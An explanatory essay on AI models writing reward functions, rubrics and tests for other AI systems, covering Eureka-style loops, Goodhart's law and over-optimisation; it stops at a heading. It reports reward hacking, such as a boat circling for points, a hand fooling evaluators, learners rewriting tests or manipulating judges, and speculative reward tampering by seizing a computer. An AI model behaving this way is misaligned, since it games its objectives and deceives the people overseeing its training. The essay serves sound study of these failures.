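# Can AI systems be trusted to write the objectives that other AI systems are trained on?

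## What is a machine-written objective, and why might it not say what its designer meant?

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Whatever produces the score is the objective. It can be a few lines of code that count points in a simulator, a list of criteria for marking an essay, or a set of tests a program must pass. For most of the field's history, people wrote objectives by hand. AI models now write many of them, and developers train other AI models on these machine-written objectives.

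The designer, a person or team, makes a request that one AI model, the author model, turns into an objective. Another AI system, the learner, then trains on that objective. The true objective is what the designer wants, and it is often never written down. The written objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true one. The learner trains only on the proxy, so where the two differ, training favours the proxy. Objectives written by people have the same problem and account for the best-known failures.

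### Reward, return and policy in one small world

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards actions that bring more of it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied it using an agent on a six-by-six grid, which walls divide into four rooms. Food sits in one corner and water in another. The agent can step in four directions, eat or drink, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Eating keeps hunger away for a single time step. Drinking relieves thirst, which then has a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step.

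The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as walking to the water when thirsty. Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent estimates the return from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries a random one. Over thousands of steps the estimates improve, which improves the policy.

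Singh and colleagues wanted agents that eat a lot. Their measure of success, the fitness function $F$, adds one point for every time step on which the agent is not hungry, and nothing for water. The obvious reward, which copies $F$ by giving a positive value when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. They searched through 3,240 reward functions, ran agents for 75,000 steps under each, and compared the results by $F$. Under the winning reward, an agent loses 0.01 per step while hungry and 0.05 per step while hungry and thirsty. Every reward that beat the best imitation of $F$ included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because agents that got too much reward for not being thirsty did not eat often enough.

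This is the reward design problem, and it has a compact statement:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[F(h_{R,E})\right]$$

The history $h_{R,E}$ is everything that happens while an agent learns from reward $R$ in environment $E$, and the expectation averages over environments. The best reward is the one whose trained agent does best on the designer's own measure, $F$. The agent maximises $R$ without ever seeing $F$, and the designer uses $R$ only as a tool for improving $F$, so a good reward need not look like the goal. A reviewer who found a penalty for thirst in a reward meant to make an agent eat would need to know the rule about thirsty agents before calling the penalty a mistake.

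In the grid, $F$ was exactly what the experimenters wanted because they had made it up. In other settings, someone also has to write $F$ and can get it wrong. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, comes with its own scores for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for having models write reward code, reports that robots scripted to hop while facing backwards, or to rock in place, earned at least 75% on those scores. Even a flawless search for an $R$ that raises these scores could therefore produce a robot that hops instead of walking or crawling.

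### From wish to behaviour

A designer's intention starts as a wish, then becomes a description of the task, a written objective and finally trained behaviour, and part of it can be lost at each stage. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which is about the boat-racing game CoastRunners.

The designers wanted an agent that races well. Goals like this rest on many assumptions that nobody thinks about, let alone writes down, such as that the boat should follow the course in the right direction and not catch fire. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification gaming* that designers seldom choose such assumptions deliberately; usually the details never occurred to them.

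The designer's wish, written as a description, was roughly to finish the race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. A person reading that description fills in the gaps with what they know about races. An author model can fill in many of them too, but it has to guess at anything specific to this designer or this game.

The written objective in CoastRunners was the game's own score, which gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Anything that nobody measures is left out at this stage, and it is easy to leave something out even in a tiny task. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.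 To rule that out, the reward would also have had to depend on the red block being the right way up and lined up with the top of the blue one.

OpenAI then trained the agent, which found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way down the track, but its scores averaged 20% higher than human players' scores.

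The last step, from objective to behaviour, introduced no error in this case, because the agent did precisely what earned points. A less capable learner might have missed the lagoon and finished a few races, and the objective would then have looked fine. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that a very good algorithm can exploit a slight error that a poorer one would never find. An objective that worked for one learner therefore may not be safe for a more capable one.

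### Which failures could better writing prevent?

The lagoon is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey how this happens with language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early in training, higher scores accompany better answers. Under heavier training, the model drifts towards kinds of answer that developers rarely showed the scorer while building it, and superficial features, such as length or an authoritative tone, start to decide the score. They call an objective misspecified if it fails to rank outputs as the true objective would. Almost any practical objective fails that test somewhere, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, over all randomised policies, two reward functions can be safe from hacking only if one of them is constant.

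Several names for the resulting failures circulate, and writers often use them interchangeably. They are worth keeping apart, because they call for different repairs.

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording of a task but not its intent. It is the broadest of the terms and also applies outside training, as when a pupil copies someone else's homework. Reward hacking is specification gaming during training, when a learner gets a high proxy score while failing the true objective. The boat and the Lego arm are cases of both. A better-written objective can prevent these failures, at least in principle. If the boat's score had depended on progress around the course, circling in the lagoon would have earned little.

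Reward tampering is interference with the scoring itself. Any objective has to exist somewhere, as a file on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and a learner that can reach it may be able to change it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a navigation system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach and, more speculatively, a very advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its reward directly. It helps to keep the objective where the learner can't change it, since careful wording does little once the learner is no longer working from what the author wrote.

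Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the objective contains no error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained with a partner bot that always went in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always went in the wrong order. The agent followed that one too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while accumulating negative reward. Both "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" fitted everything in training, and the agent had learned the second. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also classes reward tampering as goal misgeneralisation, describing it as something a learner can come to pursue even when its designer specified the goal correctly.

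The sphere reward was correct, so rewording it would not have helped, but a different training environment might have. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and they kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained with the same reward in 100-step episodes also experienced the monster-free period that followed, and they learned to stop hoarding shields then. Author models now write training environments as well as scores, and a poor environment can teach the wrong goal even when the scoring code is correct.

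### What models write

Machine-written objectives come in three main forms. One is reward code, a function, usually in Python, that reads the state of a simulator and returns a number. Most such functions are weighted sums of terms, such as one for bringing a robot's hand near a button and another for pressing it. Typically the model writes several candidates, developers train a policy on each, and the model then revises the best candidate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records one round in which a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. All eight passed the checks for coding errors, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

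A rubric is a list of criteria in ordinary language, used to score work that no simulator can, such as an essay or medical advice. For medical advice, it might give one point for naming the most likely cause and another for mentioning when to see a doctor. A second model, the judge, reads the learner's answer and awards the points. Anyone can inspect the criteria, but not how the judge applies them.

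Tests are used for tasks whose results can be checked, especially programming and mathematics. A verifier, such as a set of unit tests, runs the learner's program and reports whether it passed. The verifier is usually part of an environment that includes files, tools and a starting situation, and a model can write all of these too. Wang and colleagues think tests don't deserve their reputation for being hard to fool, because a test that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with made-up reasoning the same score as a sound derivation.

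The main alternative is a reward model learned from human choices. People pick the better answer in each pair they are shown, and a neural network learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Nobody writes this objective or can read it line by line, because it consists of the network's numerical weights. Learners still exploit it. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated hand that was being trained from human feedback to grasp an object, but learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the evaluator as if it had grasped the object. Reward code, rubrics and tests have the advantage of being text, so a reviewer can object to a particular line before training begins.

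### What changes when the author is a model

That advantage depends on someone reading the objective. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a measure of how much AI research the company's model, Claude, carries out. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, none of it fully autonomously. Writing objectives is only one part of that work. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude produces it. This applies equally to reward code and tests. The same piece describes an April 2026 project in which AI agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. Once models write the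 rubric too, a person may never look closely at what the learner is being trained to do.

There is also reason to expect machine-written objectives to fail in a more correlated way than human-written ones. A hundred engineers who each write one test will mostly forget different things, but one model writing all hundred may well forget the same thing each time, and a learner trained on the whole set is then rewarded repeatedly for the same exploit. This can happen even if each objective taken alone is better than an engineer's, as may well be the case. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that model-written rewards typically far surpass human ones, though it adds that higher benchmark scores do not by themselves establish a closer match to what the designer intended.

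The model that writes the objective and the model trained on it may also be versions of one model, with much the same training data and habits. Wang and colleagues argue, as part of a hypothesis, that when one model's judgements train another, the learner's target takes on the first model's blind spots, and that learners and evaluators adapting to each other often settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them. How strong this effect is remains to be tested by experiment. Even a learner that shares the writer's blind spots can exploit a flawed objective, because reinforcement learning finds loopholes by trial and error and can stumble into a gap that neither model would have noticed by reading.

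## How does a model write a reward function?

Most systems that have a model write reward code run the same loop. They propose several rewards, train a policy on each and revise the best one. The best-known version is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). It used an early release of GPT-4, now long out of date, to write the rewards, but the loop has changed little since. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes fourteen published methods as variations on it.

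### What the author model reads

Eureka's author model gets a description of the task, part of the simulator's source code and some general instructions. The description can be as short as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". A script cuts the source code down to the part that defines what the learner observes, such as joint angles and velocities, and leaves out any reward that came with the task. The general instructions, which hardly vary from task to task, specify a program that returns a total reward and the value of each component separately, and they forbid variables that the simulator doesn't have.

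The model has to supply whatever the task description leaves out. The description for the humanoid, for example, does not mention staying upright or running in a way a person would recognise as running.

Gaps in the source code a model is given can hurt its reward function as much as gaps in the task description. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) reran Eureka on five tasks, using a small model to write the rewards. On one task, opening a cabinet, policies trained on Eureka's rewards had the cabinet open for 7% of time steps on average, compared with 36% for policies trained on the simulator's own reward. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between the stated goal and the information about the task in the source code.

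### From sixteen candidates to one

In each round of Eureka, the model independently writes 16 reward programs, and the screening removes only those that crash. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead sent error messages back to the model until the code ran, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. Neither method tests whether the program expresses the task, though some later methods test whether it ranks successful recorded attempts above failed ones.

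Each surviving program then trains its own policy. This step takes the most computation, and it is practical only because the simulator runs on graphics chips, which can speed up training as much as a thousandfold. Even so, a full run took most of a day on a machine with eight of these chips.

A fitness function $F$ scores the trained policies. It plays the same part as in Singh and colleagues' grid world. Ma and colleagues took their formal definition of the problem from that work. People wrote $F$ for all 29 of Eureka's tasks, usually in a single line. For the humanoid, $F$ is the progress made since the previous step. For a cabinet door, it is 1 if the door is open past a certain mark and 0 otherwise. For a robot hand turning an object, it is the number of target orientations the hand reaches in a row.

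A learner could train on $F$ directly, but it would often learn very slowly. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never open the cabinet, so it almost always scores zero and can't tell which movements brought it closer. The generated reward is supposed to give partial credit for progress, such as moving the gripper towards the handle.

In each round after the first, the model revises the program whose policy got the highest $F$ in the previous round. Eureka ran five rounds and repeated the whole process five times, for up to 400 reward programs per task.

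### Feedback between rounds

Eureka gives the model the value of every reward component at regular points in training as well as a single score, because the score alone would show that a reward had done badly but not why. The prompt includes advice to rewrite the whole reward function if the success rate stays near zero, to rescale or drop a component that barely changes, and to shrink one that is much larger than the others.

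In one humanoid run, the reward component for keeping the torso high stayed between 3.02 and 3.33 throughout training, while the speed component climbed from about 1 to over 200. The model wrote that the posture component was having little effect. It adjusted both components and added a penalty for using energy, and $F$ rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only $F$, without the component figures, the average score across nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

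All of this feedback is numerical. It can reveal that a component isn't affecting training, but the model never sees how the robot moves.

### One generated reward, line by line

The program below comes from the second round of a run in which a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. The first round's reward contained only the rotation part. After reading the feedback, the model added a penalty meant to discourage fast spinning. The names and syntax here are simpler than in the original, but the arithmetic is the same.

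```python
def reward(orientation, target, spin):
    gap = abs(dot(orientation, target) - 1) / 2
    rotation = exp(-20 * gap)
    temperature = 20.0

    speed = length(spin)
    if speed > 5:
        penalty = exp(-10 * (speed - 5))
    else:
        penalty = 0

    total = rotation - penalty
    return total, {"rotation": rotation, "penalty": penalty}
```

The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, known as a quaternion. The `gap` line multiplies each of the object's four numbers by the target's corresponding number and adds the results. The sum is 1 when the two sets match, which makes `gap` 0.

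The next line turns that difference into a reward between 0 and 1. The 20 is a temperature, which controls how steeply the reward falls as the object gets further from the target. An object 30 degrees off gets a reward of about 0.71, and one 90 degrees off gets about 0.05. With a temperature of 1, the object 90 degrees off would still get 0.86, so the learner would gain little by finishing the turn. Some generated rewards divide by the temperature instead, so a larger one makes the slope gentler. The line after that stores the temperature under a name, as the instructions require, but nothing uses that name, so editing the stored value would not change the reward.

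The second block measures how fast the object is spinning. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 5 and follows an exponential with a temperature of 10 above that. The total is the rotation reward minus the penalty, so both have a weight of 1. A component's weight sets how much it counts relative to the others. Another reward in the paper, also for a hand turning an object, gives rotation a weight of 0.5, closeness of the fingertips 0.3 and a spin penalty 0.2. The final line returns the total and the separate components used for feedback.

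The penalty mistakenly shrinks as angular velocity increases, even though the model's explanation describes it as a penalty for large angular velocities. It is almost 1 just above the threshold, below 0.01 at a speed of 5.5, and close to zero for very fast spinning. The reward with explicit weights has the same mistake.

The rotation part also has a flaw. Reversing the sign of all four numbers in a quaternion leaves the orientation unchanged, so an object in exactly the right orientation can get a `gap` of 1 and almost no reward.

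Yet $F$ rose from 9.29 in the first round to 10.43 in the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the rise may be due to chance. But selection by $F$ removes a mistake only if the mistake lowers $F$, so the loop provided no basis for rejecting the program.

### Better than human rewards, and unlike them

Eureka's rewards equalled or beat the human-written ones on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%). The average improvement was 52%, after Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few very large gains would not dominate. The human rewards were strong competition because the researchers who designed the tasks had written them, and the training settings were already tuned for them.

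The comparison favours Eureka in another respect. Its figures come from the best of five runs, chosen using the same $F$ that measured their success, whereas the human rewards did not come from such a search. In Cardenoso and Caarls' rerun, the average Eureka run did worse than the simulator's original reward on all five tasks, while the best of ten runs beat it on four. They used a weaker model to write the rewards and half as many candidates per round, so their results don't refute the original finding, but they do suggest that much of Eureka's strength comes from trying many rewards and keeping the best.

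Ma and colleagues also checked whether the model was just rewording human rewards. On nine tasks, they calculated the generated reward and the human reward at every step of a training run and measured the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but outperformed them, and the correlation tended to drop as tasks got harder. Some correlations were negative. One cabinet reward had a correlation of −0.30 and scored 11.98, on a scale where training directly on $F$ scores 0 and the human reward scores 1.

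Their explanation is that the reward functions people write for hard tasks are far from the best possible, which leaves room for different and better ones. That seems plausible, but it makes the code harder to review. When a model's reward function differs greatly from what a person would have written, a reviewer can't tell from the difference alone whether it is an error or an improvement.

One of the negatively correlated rewards, again for the hand, shows how misleading a close reading of the code can be. It had a correlation of −0.26 and scored 1.45. A comment in the code describes a rotation measure between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't compute one. It gives an object half a turn away from the target the same rotation reward as an object whose four orientation numbers exactly match the target's, which looks like a fatal flaw. But the formula gives its highest value when those four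 numbers are the target's with every sign reversed, and these describe the same orientation as the target. A careful reviewer would have been right to object to the line but would probably have mispredicted its effect on training.

### Preset terms, free code and human comments

A designer can make review much easier by giving the model less to write. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had people write the reward terms in advance, and the model only filled in numbers:

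$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures a gap between what the robot is doing and what it should be doing, such as its current body height minus a target height. The model chooses the target $\psi_i$ and the weight $w_i$, and the fixed function $n_i$ turns the gap into a non-negative penalty. GPT-4 first filled in a template that described the motion in words, then turned the description into settings. Without the description, it often left out the step of moving the hand to a drawer's handle before opening the drawer.

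This system uses a planner instead of training a policy. The planner continually recalculates the robot's next movements to maximise the reward, so a person can watch and correct the robot straight away. With four successive instructions, a user got a four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system that strung together ready-made movements.

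With this approach, a reviewer needs to check only a few numbers, attached to terms that people wrote. But it is less flexible, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed terms cannot express a reward that changes over time. When Ma and colleagues adapted the approach to train policies on their own tasks, it did well on simple ones such as balancing a pole but fell far behind Eureka on robot-hand tasks, even with components taken from the human-written rewards.

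Text2Reward lets the model write free-form code, as Eureka does, but adds human feedback between rounds. A person watches a video of the trained policy, looks at its learning curve and types a comment, without seeing the code. For example, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up it should be. After one comment about its torso, the next reward produced what the user wanted. On a block-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first reward was reasonably good, but helped less when it was poor. The researchers wrote these comments themselves, so other users might do worse. Without any comments, policies trained on the generated code matched or beat those trained on expert rewards in 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

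Comments can convey preferences that the task description left out. Ma and colleagues also tried this, replacing Eureka's automatic feedback with remarks about how a humanoid was running. They then showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy and of the one Eureka had found by maximising $F$, which measured only forward progress. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments, although it ran a little slower and so scored lower on $F$.

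### Asking for safety in the prompt

If a fitness function leaves something out, the designer can try asking for it in the task description. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) did this in *DrEureka* when they moved from simulation to real robots. Straining a motor does no damage in a simulator and often raises the score, so rewards without safety terms tend to score highest. For a four-legged robot, the researchers added a safety instruction to the prompt, requesting steady running with the torso level and at a set height, and smooth leg movements within the joints' limits.

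The winning program multiplied its components together instead of adding them. In a weighted sum, enough speed can make up for a violated joint limit, whereas a product becomes zero if any component does.

The real robot failed to walk on a five-metre track when its policy was trained on a reward written without the instruction. With the instruction, it averaged 1.21 metres per second. Neither policy was trained with domain randomisation, which varies friction, weight and other physical properties during training so that the policy can cope with a real floor. The comparison between the two rewards is therefore fair, but it covers only one finished reward from each prompt. When training also used randomisation ranges chosen by the model, the average rose to 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a reward and ranges designed by people.

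The fitness function for this task scored only how close the robot came to its target speed in simulation, so the instruction affected the result only by changing which programs the model proposed. If a program that didn't follow the instruction had matched the target speed better, the loop would have selected it.

### Who picks the winner?

The designer's intent can enter this loop through the task description, the fitness function $F$, or the person or model that judges the results. The description affects what the author model is likely to propose, but $F$ determines which proposals survive. Even if the author model is careless and half of its programs contain errors like the backwards penalty, the loop can still return a reward that trains the right behaviour, given enough candidates and a good $F$. But if $F$ scores hopping backwards highly, as HumanoidBench's walking score does, the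 loop may well settle on a reward that produces something equally strange, even with an excellent author model. Trying more candidates makes that more likely.

When people write the fitness function $F$ that selects the winning reward program, much of the trust rests on $F$ rather than on the model that wrote the programs. This is fairly good news, because a one-line $F$ is easier to examine than 400 reward programs. But anything $F$ doesn't measure, such as strain on the motors, still depends on what the model writes.

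Many tasks have no usable $F$, so some methods let a judge model choose the reward function instead. The Reward Design Agent uses a model that can interpret images to rate, from still frames of the robot, how much of a task is complete. Selection by benchmark score is consistent, but it reflects only what somebody decided to measure. A judge model might detect an awkward walk that no formula covers, but it can also miss things that don't show in a picture, such as how hard a robot is pressing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested two methods that differed only in whether they selected with the benchmark's own reward or a judge model. The method using the benchmark's reward came first overall and the one using the judge came second, but the benchmark was also used to score the results.

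Cardenoso and Caarls had a model write the fitness function as well. In their system, the model reads the task description, proposes a way to measure success and writes the code for it. It does this three times, and the resulting evaluators vote on the best reward. Replacing them with measures defined by people improved the average result on most tasks. A simulated quadcopter ended up 0.35 from its target instead of 0.64, and a four-legged robot ran at 8.12 instead of 6.27. The same model wrote the rewards in both versions, so the gain came from better selection. Without the human measures, the designer provides only descriptions of the system and the task. In the main experiments, a single small model, GPT-4.1 nano, wrote both the rewards and the tests of them. If it misreads the description, the same mistake can end up in both the reward and the measure that should have caught it.

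## Why can a slightly wrong reward produce very wrong behaviour?

The size of a mistake in a reward is a poor guide to the size of its effect. The backwards penalty in Eureka's reward for the robot hand did no visible damage, while an ordinary game score sent the CoastRunners boat round in circles. The effect also depends a lot on how hard the learner optimises and on what behaviour it can reach while learning. The mathematics is the same whether a person or a model wrote the reward.

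### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort into four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the true value plus a random error, the top scorers will tend to be good, but they will also tend to be lucky. Eureka's loop runs into this when it keeps the best of 16 reward programs after one training run each, since part of the winner's lead is chance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much to discount the winner. When true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected true advantage is the proxy's advantage multiplied by

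$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variances, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average. Harder selection still brings better candidates, so noise of this kind cannot make the true result fall.

A slightly wrong reward can produce very wrong behaviour through extremal Goodhart, where optimisation reaches a region in which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model that learned from examples in which longer answers were always better. The learner writes longer and longer answers, and at some point the extra length stops improving them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, points out that extremal Goodhart is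 harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Suppose good medical answers tend to cite guidelines, because people who know the subject also know the guidelines. If a rubric gives a point for each citation, the learner can earn points by adding citations without improving its advice.

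Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. In reward design, the other agent can be the learner, which might work out what impresses the judge model and put it in every essay. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for this. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulating judges and rewriting tests among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

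### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper that also circulates with "Gaming" in place of "Hacking", gave the question a precise form. Their definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still treats as canonical, compares two reward functions over a given set of policies in a given environment. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

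$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching between the two policies improves one return and worsens the other. Ties are allowed, so a proxy that gives equal scores to two policies of different true value does not make the pair hackable.

In a small example, a learner answers a fixed request by writing one of three programs. A weak test checks the program on inputs the learner has already seen, and a strict test checks it on hidden inputs.

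| Program | True value | Weak test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on every input | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Works on half of the inputs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prints memorised answers | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weak test and the true value form a hackable pair, because moving from the half-working program to the memorised answers raises the test score from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0. The strict test never ranks a worse program above a better one, so it is unhackable when these three programs are the only policies.

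The strict test is no longer safe once the learner can randomise. Suppose the learner writes the fully working program 40% of the time and prints memorised answers the other 60%. Its expected score on the strict test is 0.4 and its expected true value is 0.8. Always writing the half-working program has a higher true value, 1, but scores 0 on the test, so the test ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

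Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this nearly always happens. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable, and any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that some policy in the set can have all its action probabilities shifted slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, meets this condition. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, which makes the result sound slightly stronger than it is.

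It doesn't help to consider only policies that come close to the best possible return, or only policies that hardly randomise, because both sets still contain an open set. But if the list of policies is finite and includes at least two that behave differently, some useful proxy exists that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. It rules out a guarantee that would hold whatever path training takes, but it leaves open how often things go wrong in practice. In the example, more training on the strict test would push the learner from 40% towards 100%, and few designers would complain. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A policy with a low proxy score and a high true value is enough to make a pair hackable, even if no learner would ever come across it, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked.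 They note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Answering that takes a measure of how far training has gone. Researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares a trained policy with its starting point:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

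$Q(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ before training, $P(x)$ is its probability afterwards, and the logarithm is natural. If training leaves these probabilities unchanged, the divergence is 0. If a model gave each of two answers half the time before training and gives one of them 90% of the time afterwards, the divergence is about 0.37.

Gao and colleagues used this measure to track over-optimisation. They needed a true objective that they could consult cheaply, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't change the language model. It writes $n$ answers,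 and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. With the made-up values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-n curve is $d - 0.25d^2$. The gold score rises from zero to a peak of 1 at $d = 2$, then falls to 0.75 at $d = 3$ and back to zero at $d = 4$. For best-of-n the divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a $d$ of 2 corresponds to about 150 answers and a $d$ of 3 to about 22,000. Someone who generated 22,000 answers and kept the top scorer would end up with a worse answer than someone who stopped at 150,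 even though its proxy score would be higher.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. With the same two numbers, its formula would peak at a $d$ of about 20, but each method has its own fitted coefficients, so the heights of the two curves are not comparable.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn, the part governed by $b$, mostly to extremal Goodhart. The downturn was smaller for larger proxies, and more training data also reduced over-optimisation. They worked out the best-of-n curve from data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is good evidence for the curve, but the gold model is itself a machine, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what human judges reward and what people actually want. The proxies were also neural networks, which tend to go wrong gradually, whereas reward code with a loophole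 can go wrong all at once.

### Why the true reward turns downwards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with geometry. The paper describes each policy by a list of numbers that records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each list is a point in a many-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected return depends on how far along that direction its point lies. The true reward and the proxy are therefore two directions with an angle between them.

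In two dimensions, this is like walking in a walled yard. Say the true reward increases towards the north and the proxy towards the north-east. A walker who follows the proxy heads north-east, and at first both rewards go up. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs 20 degrees south of east and blocks the way north-east. Following the wall eastwards still raises the proxy, because the gain from going east outweighs the loss from drifting south, but every step now lowers the true reward. The proxy was 45 degrees off from the start, but the error did no harm while the walker could keep heading north-east. The walls represent limits on behaviour, such as having a fixed amount of time to divide between actions.

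Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true reward in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They made the proxies by blending a true reward with a random one in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and this was less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

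The same picture gives a rule for when to stop. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

Here $J_1$ is the proxy return, $\eta_i$ is the point for policy $\pi_i$, and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction in the space of policies. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance moved. In terms of angles, training should stop once its path bends more than $90° - \theta$ away from the proxy's direction. In the yard, $\theta$ is 45 degrees, so the limit is also 45 degrees. The wall leads 65 degrees away from north-east, so the rule stops the walker at the wall.

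The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle $\theta$ could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than the chosen $\theta$. Designers who can evaluate the true reward, even if doing so takes a lot of resources, can estimate the angle using measures of the distance between rewards, but others have to guess it.

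### Rare and enormous errors

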